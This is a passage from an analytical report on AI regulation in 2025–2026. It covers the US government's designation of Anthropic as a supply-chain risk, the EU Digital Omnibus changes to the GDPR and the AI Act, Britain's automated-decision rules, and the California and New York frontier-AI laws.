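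Governments can also push companies to drop safeguards. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's model, without restrictions. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and lost the contract when it refused to drop that request. The government then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security. No court had required a supplier to insist on such limits, so the safeguards the government resisted went beyond the legal minimum.

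The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

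The appeals court's reasoning could affect other developers. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Many safety demands depend on developers having that ability. Signatories of the EU code, for instance, promise to manage risks throughout a model's life, which is difficult for a developer that cannot monitor or update the model after selling it. A company that sells to both the Pentagon and European customers may face demands that it cannot meet with one product.

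The pressure did not make Anthropic drop its limits. Those limits are hard to police. When a journalist asked Amodei about a strike that had reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. The designation cannot explain the wider trend, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had been relaxing earlier bans on military use since 2024.

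The same company gave up its promise to pause but kept its military limits in the same year. This may be because keeping the limits meant losing mainly one customer and the business that depends on that customer, while a pause would halt its whole business as competitors carried on.

### Product features or model development

Many of these cases support the view that demands beyond the law change product features more than model development. In Italy and Ireland, OpenAI and Meta mostly changed notices and forms. In the White House study, companies scored far better on public reporting than on protecting model weights. The safety index's reviewers gave no company higher than a D+ for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from more advanced AI. Features are also cheap, and a company can add them for one region, whereas it usually trains one model for the world.

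The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the US government's actions in 2026. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its release in June, citing national security. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI then limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, and did not launch the model publicly until 9 July. Both cases concerned access to a whole model and were over within weeks.

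Data protection authorities have also affected how models are developed. X lost the use of some training data, and the companies that made promises to the Irish authority in December 2026 will not train on messages their agents read. These demands changed the data used to train models, but probably made little difference to what the models could do.

Anyone can check whether a website has an opt-out form, but only the developer knows which data it filtered or which training run it cancelled. A researcher who counts public evidence will therefore find more changes to features than to training, even if regulators influence both equally. The safety index has the same limitation. The institute cannot observe how companies protect their model weights, so it looks at published risk assessments instead.

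Allowing for that, the evidence still favours a modified version of the claim. Demands that go beyond the law have changed features, delayed launches and removed some sources of training data. None of the cases here shows a developer building a less capable model because a regulator asked for one without a statute behind it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside auditors. If those auditors make their findings public, they could test this conclusion better than published documents can.

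## Legislatures that move the legal minimum

When a regulator and a court disagree about a rule, or no court has ruled on it, lawmakers can settle the matter by rewriting the rule. They can lower the legal minimum, so that a practice the regulator objected to becomes clearly lawful, or raise it, so that a safeguard companies had only promised becomes a legal duty. Since 2025 the EU and the UK have mostly moved towards looser rules, while California and New York have tightened theirs.

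### The Commission's proposal of November 2025

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of two bills that it presented as simplification. One amends the AI Act. The other amends the GDPR and the rules on cookies and on reporting security incidents, and it addresses several disputes that regulators and companies have been fighting in court.

The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for a company that cannot reasonably identify the people concerned, even if a later recipient can. If a broker sold an AI developer coded transcripts of calls to a bank, and the developer passed them on to that bank, the bank could match the codes to its customers, but under the Commission's wording the developer would not have handled personal data. The Commission also wanted the power to decide when coded data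 stops being personal.

A new Article 88c of the GDPR would have recognised developing and operating AI systems as a possible legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, companies would still have had to show that they needed the data and pass the balancing test. They would also have had to limit the data, be open about its use and give people an unconditional right to object. A separate exception would have covered special category data that a developer could not feasibly remove.

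The Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22 on automated decisions. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, but lawyers disagree about whether automation can be necessary when an employee could make the decision instead. Under the new wording, automation could count as necessary even if an employee could make the decision.

### The regulators' Joint Opinion 2/2026

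The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) replied in February 2026 with Joint Opinion 2/2026. In their announcement, they "strongly urge" lawmakers not to adopt the new definition, which they consider a significant narrowing that goes beyond the Court of Justice's rulings (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They also object to letting the Commission decide when coded data falls outside the law.

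The regulators had an interest in the outcome, since a narrower definition of personal data would shrink the area they supervise, but their legal point is good. The Court accepts that coded data may not be personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. It has also held that data can be personal for the company that passes it on if the next recipient can identify the people. The Commission's wording would have reversed the second ruling, although the Commission claimed to be following the Court.

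The regulators were milder on AI training. They considered a special article unnecessary because their Opinion 28/2024 already allowed developers to rely on legitimate interest in some cases. If lawmakers kept the article, the regulators wanted it to refer expressly to the three-step test, define the "operation" of an AI system and require more transparency than the GDPR normally does, according to Inside Privacy.

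The regulators welcomed a narrow exception for special category data that ends up in a training set by accident, as long as it did not cover what users type into a finished chatbot. Their support suggests that they saw a gap in the law, because the exception would add little if the GDPR already allowed such data. The EDPB's draft scraping guidelines of July 2026 suggest that the GDPR does allow it under certain conditions.

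A joint opinion does not bind lawmakers, but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed with the regulators on the definition and had opposed the change since February.

### How the Council changed its position on AI

The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, also rejected Article 88c, the AI article, at first. Latvia argued in March that exceptions for AI would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies, according to comments circulated by the Council of the EU (2026). Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a compromise draft of 15 April explicitly opposed the article.

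Tar and Newman (2026) reported that language on legitimate interest for AI had returned in a draft of 21 May. By June, much of the reform had moved into recitals, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Recitals are explanatory passages that guide the interpretation of an EU law but are not binding like its articles. In September, a leaked draft from Ireland, which had taken over the Council's presidency, again contained a full article, now numbered 88 bis.

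The member states' ambassadors failed to reach an agreement on 7 October but reached one on 21 October, after Ireland had strengthened the protection of trade secrets, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia still voted against it. Germany's objections concerned matters such as trade secrets and cookies. In September, the campaign group noyb had listed Germany among the supporters of the AI article and published the German proposal for looser rules.

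### What the Council's text would allow

The Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data but added an Article 25a on coded data (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Coded data would not be personal for an outside company that cannot identify anyone. If that company passed the data to someone who can identify people from it, the transfer would count as processing personal data. In the example of the bank's transcripts, the GDPR would therefore apply when the developer sends them to the bank. The Council's version is close to the Court's existing rulings and much less generous to companies than the Commission's.

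Article 88 bis and a related exception for special category data set these conditions, again according to Cornelißen:

1. A company may use personal data to develop or operate an AI system on the ground of legitimate interest in Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, without asking for consent.
2. It must adopt safeguards and respect the right to object in Article 21, whichever legal basis it relies on.
3. Special category data may be in the training data only incidentally, as a residue. The company may not collect it on purpose.
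4. If the company finds such data, it must delete it. If deletion is technically impossible, it must keep the data out of the system's output and away from third parties.

Most of the first two conditions already applies, as a comparison with the EDPB's guidance makes clear.

| Question | EDPB guidance | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can legitimate interest support AI training? | Yes, in some cases | Yes | Yes |
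| Does the three-step test apply? | Yes | Yes | Yes, because Article 6(1)(f) contains it |
| Can people object? | Yes, for reasons connected with their situation; an easier opt-out helps the company pass the test | Yes, without giving reasons | Yes, under the existing Article 21 |
| May special category data remain in the training set? | Only if the company filters before and after collection, among other conditions (draft) | Yes, if removal is not feasible | Yes, if it is incidental and the company deletes what it finds |

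The biggest change would be to special category data. A developer would no longer need to rely on the Cologne court's comparison with search engines to use Marta's public post about her friend Jonas's chemotherapy. It could lawfully hold the post if it had collected it by accident, but if it found the post, it would have to act even if Jonas never complained.

The next dispute would probably be over how hard a developer has to look for sensitive data. The EDPB's draft expects a scraper to filter before it collects anything, but a company that never searches its dataset may never "find" a diagnosis to delete. Regulators could argue that the general requirement of safeguards includes a duty to search, and a company could answer that lawmakers asked only for deletion.

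### Objections and reasons for the article

noyb calls the Council's position a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that any use of personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful, including the use of chats and posts from decades ago and the data of people who were never the company's customers. Its founder, Max Schrems, expects the largest American companies to benefit most, because they hold the most data.

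The claim that such use becomes automatically lawful looks too strong. An article that refers to legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) also brings in the balancing test, which a company could still fail. noyb has a stronger argument about the safeguards, pointing out that the articles the Council cites, on the right to object and on general compliance, already bind companies. If Cornelißen's reading is right, the one possible addition is that people could object even when a company relies on another basis, such as a contract.

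*Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), from the teachers' union body ETUCE, warned that naming AI in the law would create a presumption that AI's use of the data is justified, and so tilt the balance against students and staff. Judges might well reason this way, because the Cologne court drew conclusions from what lawmakers had left out of the AI Act and would probably not ignore an article that expressly favours AI. The unions also complained that the leaked September draft had dropped protections in the Commission's version, including an exclusion for children and stronger rules on transparency and objection. The October text restored a reference to the right to object, but did not restore the right in its unconditional form.

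Supporters mostly value legal certainty. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a study by the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes the article as one of the package's real gains, because doubt about the legal basis had held back European AI development. In *Digital Regulation*, the law firm Osborne Clarke expects more legal certainty without a fundamental reversal of policy. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister for European affairs, promised lower compliance costs and more innovation.

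Article 88 bis may add only modest certainty. According to *A view from Brussels*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, practitioners could already work on "a reasonably robust assumption" that legitimate interest was available. They could not predict whether a particular company would pass the balancing test, and Article 88 bis leaves that open. A smaller European developer, with fewer lawyers to interpret an EDPB opinion, might still find a clear provision useful.

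Some of the people who would apply the EU's AI proposal dislike it. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent. The sample is small and comes from one industry. The GDPR already permits such use in some cases, so the result reflects views of the present law as much as of the proposal.

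Truth on the Market, a blog that wanted a bolder reform, complained in June that the Council was giving the EDPB more to decide. That criticism still partly applies, because the October text requires the EDPB to explain how companies should code and anonymise data in practice. An authority that lost the argument about a rule could therefore still shape the rule's effect through guidance, and companies would again have to decide whether to follow advice that no court had tested.

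### What Parliament has still to decide

None of this is law yet, and the Council can start negotiating only once the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, and noyb classed 248 of those from the centre-right EPP group as weakening privacy, according to Rijo.

Parliament has to decide whether to accept a special article for AI. If it does, it could restore the unconditional right to object or add the express three-step test that the regulators asked for. It also has to decide its position on coded data and on Article 22's rules for automated decisions. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported that the Council's first compromise dropped the Commission's changes to those rules. The changes do not appear to have returned. Parliament could revive them, but the Council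 would have to agree.

Unless lawmakers provide otherwise, authorities would judge training already in dispute, such as Meta's in 2025, by the GDPR as it stood at the time. The Court of Justice could rule on special category data before the amendment passes, and Parliament and the Council would then have to decide whether to keep or replace the Court's ruling.

### The delayed AI Act

The Omnibus's AI bill moved much faster. The Council and Parliament reached a deal in early May 2026, and the member states confirmed it on 13 May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The Council gave its final approval in June, and the law took effect in July, just before the main duties for high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August.

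Those duties cover uses such as hiring software and credit scoring. CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules* gives the Council's proposed dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponement temporarily lowered the legal minimum. An employer buying a screening tool in autumn 2026 still had to obey the GDPR and discrimination law, but its supplier did not yet have to meet the AI Act's requirements on accuracy, human oversight and records.

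The same law is stricter in other respects. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, from December 2026, the law bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Ireland's privacy regulator is still examining whether X broke the GDPR when Grok produced such images. Under the new ban, regulators will no longer have to build such a case from rules about legal bases and impact assessments.

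Lawmakers also gave existing providers three months instead of six, until 2 December 2026, to start marking AI-generated content. They clarified when the EU's AI Office supervises an AI system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as policing, border control and finance. OpenAI's Italian fine was annulled because the wrong authority had issued it, so a clearer division of powers could prevent some similar annulments under the AI Act.

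### Britain's new rules on automated decisions

The UK has already loosened its version of Article 22, going further than the Commission proposed. The *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025) replaced the article with new rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by purely automated means on almost any of the usual legal bases, including legitimate interest. They must tell people about the decision and let them give their view, contest it and obtain human intervention. The stricter approach now applies mainly to special category data.

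In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR forbids employers from using software to reject job applications that no one has read, unless an exception applies. Consent is one exception, but it is doubtful when refusing could cost the applicant the job. In Britain, an employer can rely on legitimate interest if it passes the balancing test, and a rejected applicant can ask for a person to review the decision. That review happens only if applicants know about the right and use it, and someone who has applied for fifty jobs may not bother.

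The Act turned one piece of regulators' guidance into law. A decision counts as purely automated if a person had no "meaningful" involvement in it, so the rules still apply when a clerk approves every result without looking. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling, but it doesn't bind them because the Court of Justice gave it after the UK had left the EU. Ministers and British judges will therefore decide how far a person may rely on a score before the decision counts as purely automated.

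### California and New York make frameworks compulsory

American states have raised the legal minimum for frontier AI companies. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. He signed a less demanding bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used over 10^26 computing operations to train a model.

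These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or warn an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework risked damage to its reputation and perhaps a claim that it had misled customers. California's attorney general can now seek up to $1 million for each violation.

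The weakness of SB 53 is that companies write their own frameworks. A company that promises only that it "may consider" pausing has to do no more than that. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, a month after the law took effect, and SB 53 did not require it to keep the commitment.

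New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and is setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

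Neither state requires independent testing before release, so the EU code's clearest addition to the AI Act remains voluntary in the United States too. The states mostly wrote into law what the largest developers had already agreed to do. That made the laws easier to pass, and it protects the public if a company later stops keeping its promises. But the laws will change the conduct of companies with no framework, or a neglected one, more than that of companies already following a detailed one.

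### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could override these state laws with a federal one. A federal law can set a minimum that states may exceed, or it can bar them from demanding more. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it from the bill.

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. He also asked his advisers for a bill to override such laws. The order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 continues to apply unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

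By early December 2026 Congress had not passed such a law. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating, which would have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates criticized the draft, Anthropic called the wording imprecise and promised to rewrite it. The three main congressional proposals for regulating frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared in December, would all leave stronger state laws in place.

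A federal ceiling on state rules would not necessarily lower the legal minimum, because Congress could set duties stricter than California's. The danger for the states is a federal law that cancels their rules and replaces them with little. Developers' frameworks would then be voluntary again, and the FTC could act only if a company had misled its customers about them.
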